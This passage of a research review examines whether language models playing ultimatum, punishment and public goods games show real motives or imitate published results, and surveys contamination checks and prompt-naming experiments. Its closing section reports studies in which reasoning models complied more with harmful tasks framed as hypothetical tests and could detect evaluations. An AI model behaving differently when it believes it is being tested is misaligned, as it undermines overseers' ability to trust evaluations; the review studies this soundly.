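If so, the larger Llama badly misjudges that risk. As a responder, it would accept offers as low as 10% on average. Yet when it played for itself against another AI, its offers earned it 96% less than it could have earned from a partner with its own threshold. It doesn't consistently apply whatever it has learned about responders in both roles.

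Each responder in this study named a threshold but never received an offer, so none rejected one or gave up a payoff, even a hypothetical one, to punish a proposer. Half of the prompts also asked what share "I should accept", which is a request for advice. A good adviser might recommend holding out for 30% because it is a sensible bargaining position, or because the user will feel insulted by less. A high threshold in response to these prompts may therefore reflect the model's view of what people want rather than a motive of its own.

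### How stakes and partners change the threshold

In the human results Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled, larger sums slightly reduced rejections. If this effect grows with the logarithm of the sum, making the sum ten times as large reduces rejections about as much as raising the offered share by six percentage points. Three of the models in Araujo and Uhlig's study look similar at first. For each tenfold increase in the sum, the average threshold fell by 6.6 points in DeepSeek, 5.8 in Gemma and 4.9 in the smaller Llama. The thresholds of GPT-5 mini and Mistral hardly changed, and the larger Llama's rose by 2.7 points.

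These averages hide large differences between partners. Araujo and Uhlig also fitted equations with separate effects for each pairing, from which one can work out approximate thresholds:

- **Gemma**, advising a human who faces a human proposer, asks for about 35% of $10 but only 6% of $1,000. When it plays for itself against another AI, its threshold barely moves, from 19% at $10 to 16% at $10,000.
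- **The smaller Llama** tells human responders to insist on exactly half, whatever the sum. Against another AI, playing for itself, it would accept 23% of $10 and practically nothing at the highest stakes.
- **The larger Llama**, playing for itself against another AI, asks for about 2% of $10 and 53% of $10,000. In every other pairing it starts at about 7% and falls to practically nothing.

The equations contain no separate estimate for DeepSeek when both players are human, probably because one of its four pairings produced no usable answers. Its average of 16.5% may therefore not cover the same conditions as the other averages.

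In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a player with a fixed α has the same minimum acceptable share whatever the sum and whoever proposes the split. No single α can describe the larger Llama, which accepts smaller shares of $10 than of $10,000, but only when both players are AIs. A motive could depend on the partner, since someone might resent a greedy person more than a greedy machine. But it is hard to think of a motive that would produce this pattern, which looks more like a reaction to the wording of the prompt.

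*Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) repeated the experiment on five consumer products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini. All five offered between 30% and 47% on average, without the extremes of the earlier models. Their thresholds fell as the stakes rose, and were 11 to 26 points higher when they acted for a human. In Araujo and Uhlig's study, only the smaller Llama had a clearly higher threshold when acting for a human, and the other five models had lower ones.

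Gu suggests that repeated rounds of reinforcement learning with human feedback have led models to behave as if they were human. The offers are closer to the human average, but they would also move closer if a model had become better at reproducing published results or had been trained on the ratings of people who like fair splits. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, and it compares finished products rather than one model before and after a stage of training.

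Araujo and Uhlig attribute the overly generous offers to an overcorrection from training for politeness. This explanation has the same weakness, because they tested no base model and so couldn't tell whether the generosity was there before instruction tuning.

### Do the models parrot the literature?

In a footnote, Araujo and Uhlig mention a fourth possibility, a "parrot mode" in which models merely copy responses from the experimental literature. They think it plays little or no role, based on their analysis of the models' written explanations.

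The models' explanations are weak evidence, and Araujo and Uhlig themselves warn that they don't reliably show how a model arrived at an offer. They also found models that moved away from equal splits but kept justifying their offers in terms of fairness. A model can copy a result and make up an argument for it without mentioning where the result comes from.

Some of the explanations even suggest the opposite. Quite a few use game theory, and most of those in Spock mode use backward induction. That argument appears in almost every introduction to the ultimatum game, usually followed by the finding that people don't behave this way. Other explanations misuse the vocabulary, calling the game zero-sum although a rejection leaves both players with nothing, or recommending "tit-for-tat" in a game with only one round. The models seem to have picked up this language from writing about games in general,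 and to use it without much regard for the game in the prompt.

In this study, the pattern of the models' choices is better evidence against parroting than their explanations are. A model that repeated one famous result would give roughly the same answer in all 16 conditions. For both Llamas, the size of the sum and the types of player account for over 80% of the variation in thresholds, so their answers are regular but far from constant. This rules out copying a single number, but the models could still be combining several learned associations, such as one linking "advice to a person" with "insist on half".

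### Gemma and the dislike of being ahead

Researchers can also compare models with people by estimating the two weights in the Fehr–Schmidt formula, α for the dislike of being behind and β for the dislike of being ahead. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) did this for Gemma-7B, an older and smaller relative of the Gemma model above. The model played both roles with sums from 2 to 10 units, 100 times per configuration. For each sum, the researchers looked for the lowest offer that the model accepted more than half the time.

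That offer was close to 1 unit, so Gemma accepted practically anything above zero. Its reported α is about 0.454 and its β about 0.542, compared with reported typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. Gemma's values would imply a stronger aversion to being ahead (β) than to being behind (α), the reverse of the usual human pattern and of what Fehr and Schmidt assume.

The α doesn't fit the acceptances, though. A responder who accepts a share *s* below one half must have an α no larger than s / (1 − 2s). If she accepts 1 unit out of *N*, this becomes:

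α ≤ (1/N) / (1 − 2/N) = 1 / (N − 2)

For 1 unit out of 10, the limit is 1/8, or 0.125. A responder with an α of 0.454 has a minimum acceptable share of 0.454 / 1.908, about 24%, and would reject both 1 and 2 units out of 10. The reported value is possible only for the smallest sums, since accepting 1 unit out of 4 allows an α of up to 0.5. Corazzini and colleagues may have combined estimates from different sums, but the main text doesn't give the calculation. Accepting every positive offer sets only an upper limit on a responder's α, so her α could be zero.

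The estimate of β is also uncertain, because Corazzini and colleagues infer it from Gemma's average offer, and offers in this game can reflect either guilt or caution. A proposer who keeps the larger share has a utility of (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s), where *s* is now the share she offers. Giving away one more unit lowers her payoff by 1 and shrinks the gap by 2, which is worth 2β to her, so she wants an equal split whenever β is above 0.5, even if the responder would accept less. But a proposer with a β of zero may also offer half because she fears rejection. The explanations in Araujo and Uhlig's study suggest that caution, or at least the language of caution, is common in models.

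Gemma-7B makes generous offers and accepts almost anything, so even without the formula it is fairly clear that it has little tendency to punish. It is unclear whether it dislikes being ahead more than being behind, because it may not dislike being ahead at all.

### Models that reason before they answer

Developers now train many models to write out their reasoning before they answer. This could matter a great deal in economic games, since a few lines of arithmetic show that punishing costs money. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary and reasoning versions of models from five developers, with 100 trials per model and game.

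In the ultimatum game, each model stated the smallest offer out of 100 points that it would accept. In a second game, the model had given its partner 50 points, which doubled when transferred, and the partner had given nothing back. The model could then pay to remove 30 of the partner's points. In a third game, the model watched one player take points from another and could again pay to remove 30 points from the offender.

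| Model | Minimum acceptable offer | Punished as the victim | Punished as a bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 6.8% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 7.6% | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 21.9% | 79% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.1% | 92% | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 22.1% | 74% | 100% |
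| Qwen3-30B | 27.5% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B with thinking | 21.2% | 57% | 59% |

Several of these models punish a great deal in their stated choices. Reasoning made models in all five families less likely to punish as victims. But it raised the minimum offer that DeepSeek and Claude would accept, and their punishment as bystanders also rose slightly. Reasoning therefore doesn't simply make a model maximise its money.

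The Claude and Qwen rows each compare one model with its extended thinking switched on and off, so the differences come from what the model does before answering rather than from separate training. The other pairs are different models, and Li and Shirado have to assume that they share most of their training.

GPT-4o is the strangest case because it nearly always punished someone who harmed a stranger but rarely punished someone who had cheated it. The partner who cheated it in the second game ended up with 200 points and left the model with 50, while the offender in the bystander game gained only 30. A dislike of having less than others should make a victim more willing to punish, so it doesn't explain GPT-4o's choices. Disapproval of taking things from others fits better, because the partner in the second game failed to give but took nothing.

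Li and Shirado also didn't tell the models whether they would meet the other players again. The punishment may have been a way to secure better treatment in later rounds, so it is weaker evidence of punishment for its own sake than Fehr and Gächter's results with changing groups.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. Before contributing, each copy chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on each other. Each token spent either raised another member's payoff by 1 or lowered it by 3.

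The human comparison comes from a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. People contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and by the end 93% of them had chosen the group with sanctions. Llama 3.3 came very close, with 18.7 tokens and over 99% in that group. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 contributed about 14 tokens and also chose the group with sanctions nearly every time. The reasoning models contributed less than the ordinary ones. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and usually avoided the group with sanctions, and 69% of its choices counted as free riding.

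But the models that cooperated like people did not punish like them. People punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. The ratio of punishments to rewards was 0.06 for Llama 3.3, 0.05 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.00 for GPT-4o. It was below 1 in every other model, and the highest was 0.88, in a single run of o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting.

These ratios exaggerate the difference somewhat. Llama groups where almost everyone contributes have few free riders to punish, and a low ratio can also mean that a model gives many rewards. But o1-mini punished only 0.6 times per reward even though its groups were full of free riders. It did, however, spend little time in the group where it could punish or reward.

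The models' preference for rewarding is hard to justify by its effect, because a reward gives another player only what it costs the giver, while a punishment token removes three times its cost. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether the models understand deterrence or simply favour friendly interactions. Friendliness learned in later training would produce this pattern, but they didn't test that explanation by comparing training stages.

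### What copying would predict

If models simply copied the best-known finding about the ultimatum game, their thresholds should cluster around 20 or 30%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-30B are in or near that range, but GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral are not. The public goods results also count against simple copying. The instructions in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment called it a "public goods game", so the models could easily have recognised it, but they preferred rewards where people preferred punishment.

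A model that accepts almost any offer could still be copying, though, because accounts of the ultimatum game usually give both the theoretical answer and the human one. A model would behave like GPT-5 mini, and use the same backward induction in its explanations, whether it copied the theory or worked out the payoffs for itself. Mistral's demand for nearly half matches neither answer and probably comes more from general ideas about fair shares.

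This affects how much we can learn from a rejection. In the earlier example, a model with a motive rejects a 20% offer with a probability of 0.8, and an imitating model with a probability of 0.7. If an imitating model is about as likely to copy the theory as the human result, the second number might be closer to 0.4. A rejection would then double the odds of a motive, raising its probability from 50% to 67% instead of 53%. The 67% figure applies only if we don't know which answer the model tends to copy. For a model that reliably repeats the human result, a rejection is as uninformative as before.

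## Checking whether the experiment was in the training data

A model's rejection of an unfair offer would be stronger evidence of a motive if the model had not been trained on descriptions of how people play the ultimatum game. Researchers therefore check for contamination, which means that the test material or descriptions of its results appear in the training data. They can search the training data, question the model, measure how well it predicts a passage, or use experiments too new to be in the training data.

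### Searching the training text

A search needs the training text, which the developers of most leading models don't release. But several large collections are public, including the Pile, Dolma, and Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers draw on. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search engine for 46 terabytes of such text. It keeps the text in a compressed, sorted index, so it can count exact matches for a string within seconds.

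To check a test item, Xu and colleagues cut it into overlapping strings of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and look up every string. The item's score is:

η = strings that occur at least once in the collection / all strings in the item

Xu and colleagues call an item clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between. Of 24 widely used tests of language models, 12 had more than trivial contamination. For question-and-answer tests, they looked up only the questions, but a large majority of the contaminated questions appeared with the correct answer.

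A researcher would search the training data for a punishment experiment's instructions, then read the matching documents to see whether they also report the results, because a model can't learn what people did from the instructions alone.

Exact matching misses reworded text. An English word and the space after it take about six characters, so each string covers about eight words. Changing every eighth word of a famous instruction sheet can therefore bring η down from 100% to zero, although an economist would still recognise the experiment. The search can also produce false positives, because many instruction sheets share standard sentences about payment and anonymity.

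Short phrases survive rewording better than long ones. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counts phrases in the Pile, which has 383 billion tokens, and in a version of Dolma with 2.6 trillion. It combines the counts for variants with and without a capital letter and with straight and curly apostrophes. Counting "ultimatum game" the same way would show how often the game is mentioned, but not what is written about it. According to the paper, this version of Dolma only approximates the text used to train the model OLMo 2.

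It also searched the data for OLMo 2's later training. Some of that data consists of pairs of answers, one preferred and one not, and the counts include both. Finding an answer that refuses an unfair split would therefore not show that training encouraged refusal.

A search of the training data will almost certainly find the famous games. *Dolma* (2024) reports that the second and third largest web sources in its collection are nature.com and frontiersin.org, which both publish research papers. *Egalitarian motives in humans*, a study in which people paid to raise and lower others' incomes, appeared in *Nature*. Even if the full article is missing, the abstract reports the main result.

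How much a model learns from a text also depends on how often the text appears in its training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) planted test questions in a small model's training text. Four copies of the planted material inflated the model's score by about one percentage point, and 144 copies inflated it by 19 points. A single match for an obscure experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model can use it, but the ultimatum game probably appears many times, because textbooks and lecture notes have covered it for decades.

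### Asking the model what it remembers

A recall probe tests whether a model can name an experiment or reproduce its instructions or results. It works on any model that answers questions, even if the training data is secret. The table gives a probe for the ultimatum game. Each question goes in its own new conversation, and the model plays the game in a separate one, so that the probe doesn't influence how it plays.

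The correct answers come from published accounts of the game. For the question about responders, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that people almost always accept offers of half or more and almost never accept offers of less than 10%.

| Question | Possible answer | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Which experiment is this? (The description avoids "ultimatum", "proposer" and "responder".) | The ultimatum game, Güth and colleagues, 1982 | The model recognises the game from its rules, so script retrieval is possible |
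| | A different game | The model may follow the wrong script |
| | No name | Script retrieval is less likely with this wording, though a model may react to features it cannot name |
| Continue these instructions. (The prompt gives the first half of a published sheet.) | The original wording | The sheet was very probably in the training data, perhaps in many copies |
| | Similar instructions in other words | The model knows what such sheets usually contain |
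| | A refusal | Very little, since the model may simply avoid reproducing long texts |
| What do most responders do when offered 5%, and when offered 50%? | Reject the first and accept the second | The model knows the human result or can guess it |
| | Accept both, since any money is better than none | The model gives the theory in place of the human result |
| What was the average offer in the 1982 experiment? | 36.7%, the correct figure | The model has probably learned a detail from the paper or a summary of it |
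| | About 40% | The model knows the general pattern or has guessed |
| What was the average offer in this other experiment? (The experiment is invented.) | A precise figure | The model makes up results, so its other answers count for less |
| | It knows of no such experiment | Its other answers are more credible |

The probe is weakest where the model could guess the answer. Someone who has never heard of the ultimatum game could still predict that people reject an offer of 5%, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the game was in the training data. A wrong answer doesn't rule it out either, because the model might answer correctly if the question were worded differently.

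Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, tested whether models can reanalyse the data behind published studies. To check that the models weren't just remembering the answers, they ran a recall probe on 180 papers. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 each paper's reference and claim, but no data, and asked whether it knew the paper, what the paper had found, and what the main test statistic and sample size were. The prompt also told the model not to guess and asked it to rate its confidence from 1 to 10.

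Claude claimed to recall 14 of the 180 papers, but none of the effect sizes it gave was within 0.20 of the published value. Holtdirk and colleagues compared effects as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

This is good evidence that Claude had not memorised the numbers. It is much weaker evidence that Claude had not memorised the findings, because the prompt already stated what each paper had found. The sample is also small. Even if all 14 answers contained a usable number, a model that got such values right 19% of the time would still miss all 14 in about one test in twenty. The papers also came from a broad sample of social science published between 2009 and 2018, so most are probably far less famous than the ultimatum game.

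Exact effect sizes are hard to reproduce even with the data. When Claude had the data and the full paper, and had to run the analysis itself, it came within 0.05 of the original effect size in only 24% of studies. Holtdirk and colleagues also point out that a model might benefit from having seen a study without recalling its effect size, for example by understanding the prompt better. A model could punish free riders because it has learned that people do, without remembering how many points free riders lost in Fehr and Gächter's experiment.

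### Measuring how well the model predicts a passage

Because training makes the words of a passage more probable, it leaves a trace. A membership test estimates from that trace whether a particular passage was in the training data. For a passage of *n* tokens, it starts from the average loss:

L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | text before it)

A low L means that the model predicts the passage well. But the model predicts plain, conventional passages well even if it has never seen them, so without a comparison, a low L is little evidence that the passage was in the training data.

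Suppose a researcher writes 19 paraphrases of an instruction sheet and calculates L for all 20 versions. If the model never saw the sheet, and the original doesn't differ in style from the paraphrases, the original has a 1 in 20 chance of getting the lowest loss. The lowest loss would then be evidence of exposure at the usual 5% level. Matching the style is difficult, though, because paraphrases are often clumsier than the original.

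Changing only the order of the items in a text avoids that problem. If the sheet ends with six comprehension questions in no particular order, there are 6! = 720 ways to arrange them. A model that has never seen the sheet should give the published order the highest probability by chance only once in 720 tests. But many such lists run from easy to hard, and a model could give that order a higher probability without having seen the list.

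Both tests need the probabilities of individual tokens, which many commercial services don't provide. They can also miss a text that the model saw only a few times, since *Train Once, Answer All* reports that models almost completely forget minor contamination by the end of training. Most importantly, they test only for specific wording. If a model never saw a particular instruction sheet, a membership test on that sheet would be negative even if the model was trained on many summaries of the experiment.

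### Using experiments the model could not have read

A model's training text can't include a result that didn't exist when developers collected the text. Developers usually publish the date when the text ends, called the training cutoff, so researchers can test a model on later experiments even when the text is secret.

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested whether language models could predict the results of 276 economic experiments in real-world settings, published between 2000 and 2024. For each finding, the model chose among the true conclusion, its opposite, and a statement that there was no relationship. One true conclusion was that housing vouchers reduce employment. GPT-4o was right on 78% of 1,261 conclusions, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

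Chen and colleagues then split the papers by year of publication. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so if its accuracy had depended on memory, it should have been less accurate on the papers from 2024. It was most accurate on those papers.

Three problems make this result less reassuring. Economists often circulate working papers for years before a journal accepts them, so GPT-4o may well have read earlier versions of some of the 2024 papers. Results from some years may also be easier to guess than results from others. Finally, GPT-4o was predicting what people did, which is a different task from making its own choices in an economic game.

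Writing new test material gives researchers more control over what a model could have seen. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, studied judgements about broken rules. In one published scenario, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind man's well-trained guide dog violates only the text of the rule, while a naughty monkey violates only its purpose. The researchers wrote matching new cases and gave the published and new cases to 115 people and four models. They finished collecting answers in January 2025, and the latest training cutoff among the models was May 2024.

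The text and the purpose of a rule influenced every model's answers in the new cases as well as the old. Unexpectedly, people gave the text slightly less weight in the new cases than in the old ones, and so did all four models. The models couldn't have copied that shift, because no answers to the new cases had been published.

But the new cases closely resembled the old ones. The guide dog became a service dog, and the monkey became a squawking parrot. A model that had learned the pattern of the published scenarios could have applied it to these without having memorized any of the text. Changing $10 to $14 and renaming the players in an ultimatum game would have the same weakness. By the time Nunes and colleagues repeated the study with newer models, the new cases were also online, and the researchers no longer claimed that the models couldn't have seen them.

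Checks of this kind are rare. As Hullman and colleagues report, *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 comparisons of models with human participants. It mentions three studies that used new data of some kind, such as results from after the cutoff or results that nobody had yet collected. Only one of the 53 comparisons, by Hewitt and colleagues, also compared a model's predictions for novel scenarios with people's predictions of the same data.

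The human forecasts show how well someone can predict the results without having read them. On a correlation measure adjusted for measurement error, GPT-4 scored 91% and laypeople recruited online scored 84%. If ordinary people can predict most of the variation in experiments they have never heard of, a model can presumably do so from general knowledge of how people behave. High accuracy on new experiments is therefore evidence against the model having recalled the results, but it is what one would expect from a model trained on a great deal of writing about people.

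Hullman and colleagues also describe a method that works even if the model has memorised some of the material. A researcher defines a complete set of games, for instance by varying the number of players and the sums of money, and draws games from it at random. The researcher uses some of these to choose the best prompt and the rest to measure how well the model predicts human play. The resulting estimate of accuracy is valid for the whole set, including any memorised games, but it doesn't show whether the accuracy comes from memory or something else.

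### Knowing a result and acting on it

Finding a famous game in a model's training data is almost no evidence about whether the model has a motive for punishing unfairness. The game is almost certain to be there whether the model has a motive or only imitates, because both kinds of model would have been trained on the same textbooks.

A negative check is more informative, but researchers can expect one only for obscure or new experiments. If a search finds nothing, the model fails the probe, and the experiment came after the training cutoff, then the model is probably not repeating a document. Script retrieval or a general tendency to retaliate could still explain its behavior, and researchers have to disguise the game or change its payoffs to test for those.

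Contamination checks also measure what a model has read or can state, which may differ from how it plays. GPT-5 mini would accept almost any offer, but it could very likely explain that most people reject the lowest ones. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes that models tend to reject low offers unless the prompt tells them to act as purely rational maximisers. That instruction changes the choice but presumably not what the model knows about the human results.

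Anthis and colleagues give another example of published results that models failed to reproduce. In the 11–20 game, each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives them, plus 20 more for asking for exactly one point less than the opponent. The median human choice is 17, but the models in a study by Gao and colleagues almost always chose 19 or 20. A model can also reproduce a pattern of play that it picked up from its training text but can't state when asked.

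Nunes and colleagues came close to testing whether models act on a published result. Earlier research had found that people who must answer within four seconds pay more attention to a rule's purpose, and that those who must wait 15 seconds pay more attention to its text. Nunes and colleagues gave models the same instructions. The models answered with a single token either way, so the instructions couldn't change how long they had to think. Their only reason to answer differently was the published finding or a general idea of how hurried people behave.

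GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 ignored the instructions. Claude 3 Opus partly followed the human pattern. When someone had violated only the text of a rule, it classified the rule as broken in 98% of delayed answers and 89% of hurried ones. But when someone had violated only the purpose, its answers shifted in the opposite direction from people's. In a later round, the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku reproduced the human pattern for both text and purpose. The published finding was available to all of these models, so availability alone doesn't determine whether a model acts on a result. However, Nunes and colleagues report no test of whether each model had learned the finding, so GPT-4o may have disregarded it or never learned it.

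To test whether recall affects choice, an experimenter would have to change what a model knows and see whether its play changes. The experimenter could invent a punishment game and train three copies of a model on different reports about it. In the first copy's reports, 70% of people reject a certain offer. In the second copy's reports, 20% do, and the third copy's reports give only the rules. The experimenter would then use a recall probe to check that the first two copies can state their results, and have each copy play the game in a new conversation that doesn't mention the reports.

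Suppose the first copy rejects the offer 60% of the time and the second 30%. The reports differed by 50 percentage points and the choices by 30, so 60% of the difference in the reports carried over to the choices. If both copies passed the probe but played alike, the reports would have taught them the result without affecting their choices. The copies should also play a few games that the reports didn't cover. If they differed only in the invented game, that would suggest they were copying the reported result. A difference in every game would suggest that the reports had changed a general tendency to punish.

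Such an experiment need not be very expensive. *Train Once, Answer All* put the material for many experiments into a single training run and reproduced five results that researchers had previously obtained in individual runs. But its model had only about a billion parameters and may be too small to play economic games sensibly.

For existing commercial models, researchers could only run a weaker version of this test. They could collect published experiments with unusual results, such as those in cities where students punished generous players, and test separately whether each model recalls the results and how it plays the same games. If a model departed from the standard pattern only in the experiments it could recall, copying would be the likely reason. This would be difficult because models probably recall famous experiments best, and most of those are the source of the standard pattern.

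## Naming or hiding the experiment

Researchers can test whether a model's knowledge of an experiment affects its choices by running the experiment twice and naming it in only one of the prompts. A person who resents a stingy offer resents it whether or not anyone mentions the ultimatum game. If a model rejects $2 out of $10 only when the prompt names the game, it has no general tendency to punish unfairness. Its rejections come from the name or from something the model associates with it.

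Getting the same result under both prompts does not rule out imitation. A model that rejects the $2 each time may have a standing disposition, or it may have recognised the game from its rules without needing the name.

### The PsyAgentBench experiments

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, used this comparison on classic psychology experiments. His benchmark, PsyAgentBench, runs each experiment in 12 versions, which combine three choices:

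- **Name.** The prompt either names the experiment, for example as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, or presents it as a routine task.
- **Content.** The task is either the textbook one or an invented one with the same structure.
- **Persona.** The prompt describes the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, or as skeptical and comfortable disagreeing, or gives it no personality.

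Bose ran each version 20 times with 8 to 12 items per run, and released 41,904 trials from seven experiments. Two of the seven didn't work as intended, so his main results come from the other five.

In Asch's experiment, a participant says which of three lines matches a reference line, after several actors have given the same wrong answer. The right answer is obvious, but people go along with the group about 37% of the time. In Bose's version, the model reads the scripted answers of five other participants before giving its own. The invented version replaces the lines with strings of symbols.

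When the prompt neither assigned a persona nor named the experiment, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group. Naming the experiment raised its conformity to 83.3% of trials with lines and 39.2% with symbols. Two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, stayed below 1% in every version without a persona. None of the three models therefore has a stable tendency to conform, at least in this task.

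When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it gave the correct answer in its explanation but then went with the group's answer. It conformed 83% of the time, while a model reproducing the published rate should have conformed about 37% of the time. It may have retrieved the script "participants in this study conform" and applied it too consistently. It may also have been following an instruction, because the study's name contains the word "conformity", which the model could have read as an instruction even if its training data never mentioned Asch.

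The larger Llama took more prompting to conform. With both the name and the agreeable persona, it conformed in 46.2% of trials on the textbook task but only 3.8% on the invented one. If it had only been following the persona's preference for group harmony, it should have conformed on both. The drop suggests recall, or a script so closely tied to the textbook lines that symbols don't trigger it. Llama models also made more mistakes with the symbols when they answered alone, up to 10%, but that should raise the rate of wrong answers, so it doesn't explain the drop. With the same name and persona, gpt-oss-120B's conformity rate fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%, which fits a general script or simply following the persona better than recall.

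Bose ran the other four experiments on gpt-oss-120B alone. The table gives its results without a persona in four of the five.

| Effect | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity (share of trials) | 37% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Framing (difference in percentage points) | 50 | 2.0 | 61.9 | 1.9 | 78.7 |
| Anchoring (0 = ignores the anchor, 1 = adopts it) | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
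| Sunk cost (difference in percentage points) | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Framing is the tendency to prefer a sure outcome when a choice is described in terms of gains, and a gamble when the same choice is described in terms of losses. The textbook example concerns a disease outbreak, and Bose's invented examples concern failures in logistics. When the experiment was not named, the model took the sure option almost every time under either description. When it was named, the model showed the human pattern more strongly than people do, and the effect was larger on the invented examples. If the model were recalling the textbook result, the effect would be larger on the textbook example. The results would fit a model following a script, since a model that has learned that framing studies show a difference between gains and losses can produce that difference for any story.

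Anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate, hardly depended on whether the experiment was named. The number did not affect the model's estimate when the model could already give the answer, but the model used it as its estimate when the quantity was invented. Bose points out that using the number may be sensible in that case, because the model had no other information.

The sunk cost effect, in which people continue a failing project because they have already invested in it, did not appear in any of the 12 versions, where it was at most 1.9 points in either direction. So naming an experiment is not enough to make this model reproduce its result. However, the task may have been too easy, because the model was told that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping would cost less.

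### Why the wrong-name condition matters

PsyAgentBench gives models either the correct name of the experiment or no name, never a wrong one, so it can't distinguish a model that recognises the experiment from one that does whatever the name suggests. Bose suggests telling a model in a conformity task that it is in a study of anchoring. If it then behaved as people do in anchoring studies, it would be following the name and ignoring the task. If it conformed, it would have identified the real experiment from its structure, or would have some tendency to conform that it doesn't show without a label.

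Models can accept false labels. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), researchers gave models in group games a false label for their model family, then asked which family they belonged to. The models repeated the false label in 78% of answers and gave the true one in 11%. Models may detect a wrong name for an experiment more easily, because the prompt contains the rules of the game, which can contradict the name.

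### What the personas and refusals changed

A one-sentence description of a personality often had as much effect as naming the experiment. The skeptical persona eliminated conformity in all three models. In gpt-oss-120B, it also reversed the framing effect when the experiment was named, to −31.9 points on the textbook content and −45.6 on the invented content. In one of the two experiments that failed, another participant made a costly request of the model, either after doing it a favour or without having done one. The agreeable persona always complied and the skeptical one almost never did, with or without the favour, so the experiment couldn't test reciprocity, one of the main explanations of human punishment.

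Bose attributes these effects to two particular sentences rather than to agreeableness as a trait, because "comfortable disagreeing with others" is close to an instruction not to conform.

The fifth main experiment asked the model to divide points between members of its own group and another group, where the groups rested on something trivial such as a taste in paintings. People favour their own group in this task. The model often refused to do it at all:

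| Refusals | No persona | Agreeable | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook, unnamed | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Textbook, named | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Invented, unnamed | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Invented, named | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Naming the study increased refusals for the textbook groups and reduced them for groups formed by a coin flip, perhaps because the name made it clearer that the coin-flip task was harmless. When the model divided the points, it showed some favouritism in the named versions. But Bose warns that refusals removed different numbers of answers from each condition, so the remaining answers are hard to compare. He nearly missed the refusals because his program had counted them as unreadable answers.

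None of the five main experiments is a punishment game, so they show only how a name can affect a model's choices in general. All the results except those for conformity come from a single model. Each experiment used one scenario for each kind of content, so the larger framing effect on invented content could be due to the particular story used.

### Models that recognise a test

Human participants can also pick up on cues about what an experiment is testing, which psychologists call demand characteristics, and act accordingly. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a study by Mummolo and Peterson, with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis didn't change the effects of the treatments. That result contrasts strikingly with a model that goes from 0% to 83% when it is given the name of the study, although the experiments were different.

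Naming an experiment also tells the model that it is in one, and models sometimes behave differently in tests for reasons unrelated to the experiment. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) tested three reasoning models on 150 harmful tasks, each in a realistic and an obviously hypothetical version, such as forging a transcript for Stanford University or for "Test University". One model, QwQ, did 36.2% of the realistic tasks and 69.7% of the hypothetical ones. The other two also complied more often with the hypothetical versions.

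Abdelnabi and Salem then found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguished reasoning about being tested from other reasoning, and edited the model to strengthen or weaken it. Strengthening it raised QwQ's compliance on realistic tasks to 56.3%, and weakening it lowered compliance to 28.8%. In Qwen3, weakening it raised compliance from 20.1% to 41.8%. Recognising a test can therefore raise or lower compliance depending on the model, so researchers can't apply one standard correction to the results of economic games.

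Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 open models. Given one transcript of a test and one of ordinary use, the best model would pick out the test about 71% of the time, compared with 82% for people and 50% for guessing. Some models relied on the prompt's format. Gemma 2 9B, for example, fell from 68% to 51% when the researchers gave tests and ordinary requests the same mix of formats. A punishment game with a payoff table and a required answer format may therefore look like a test even if the prompt never mentions one.

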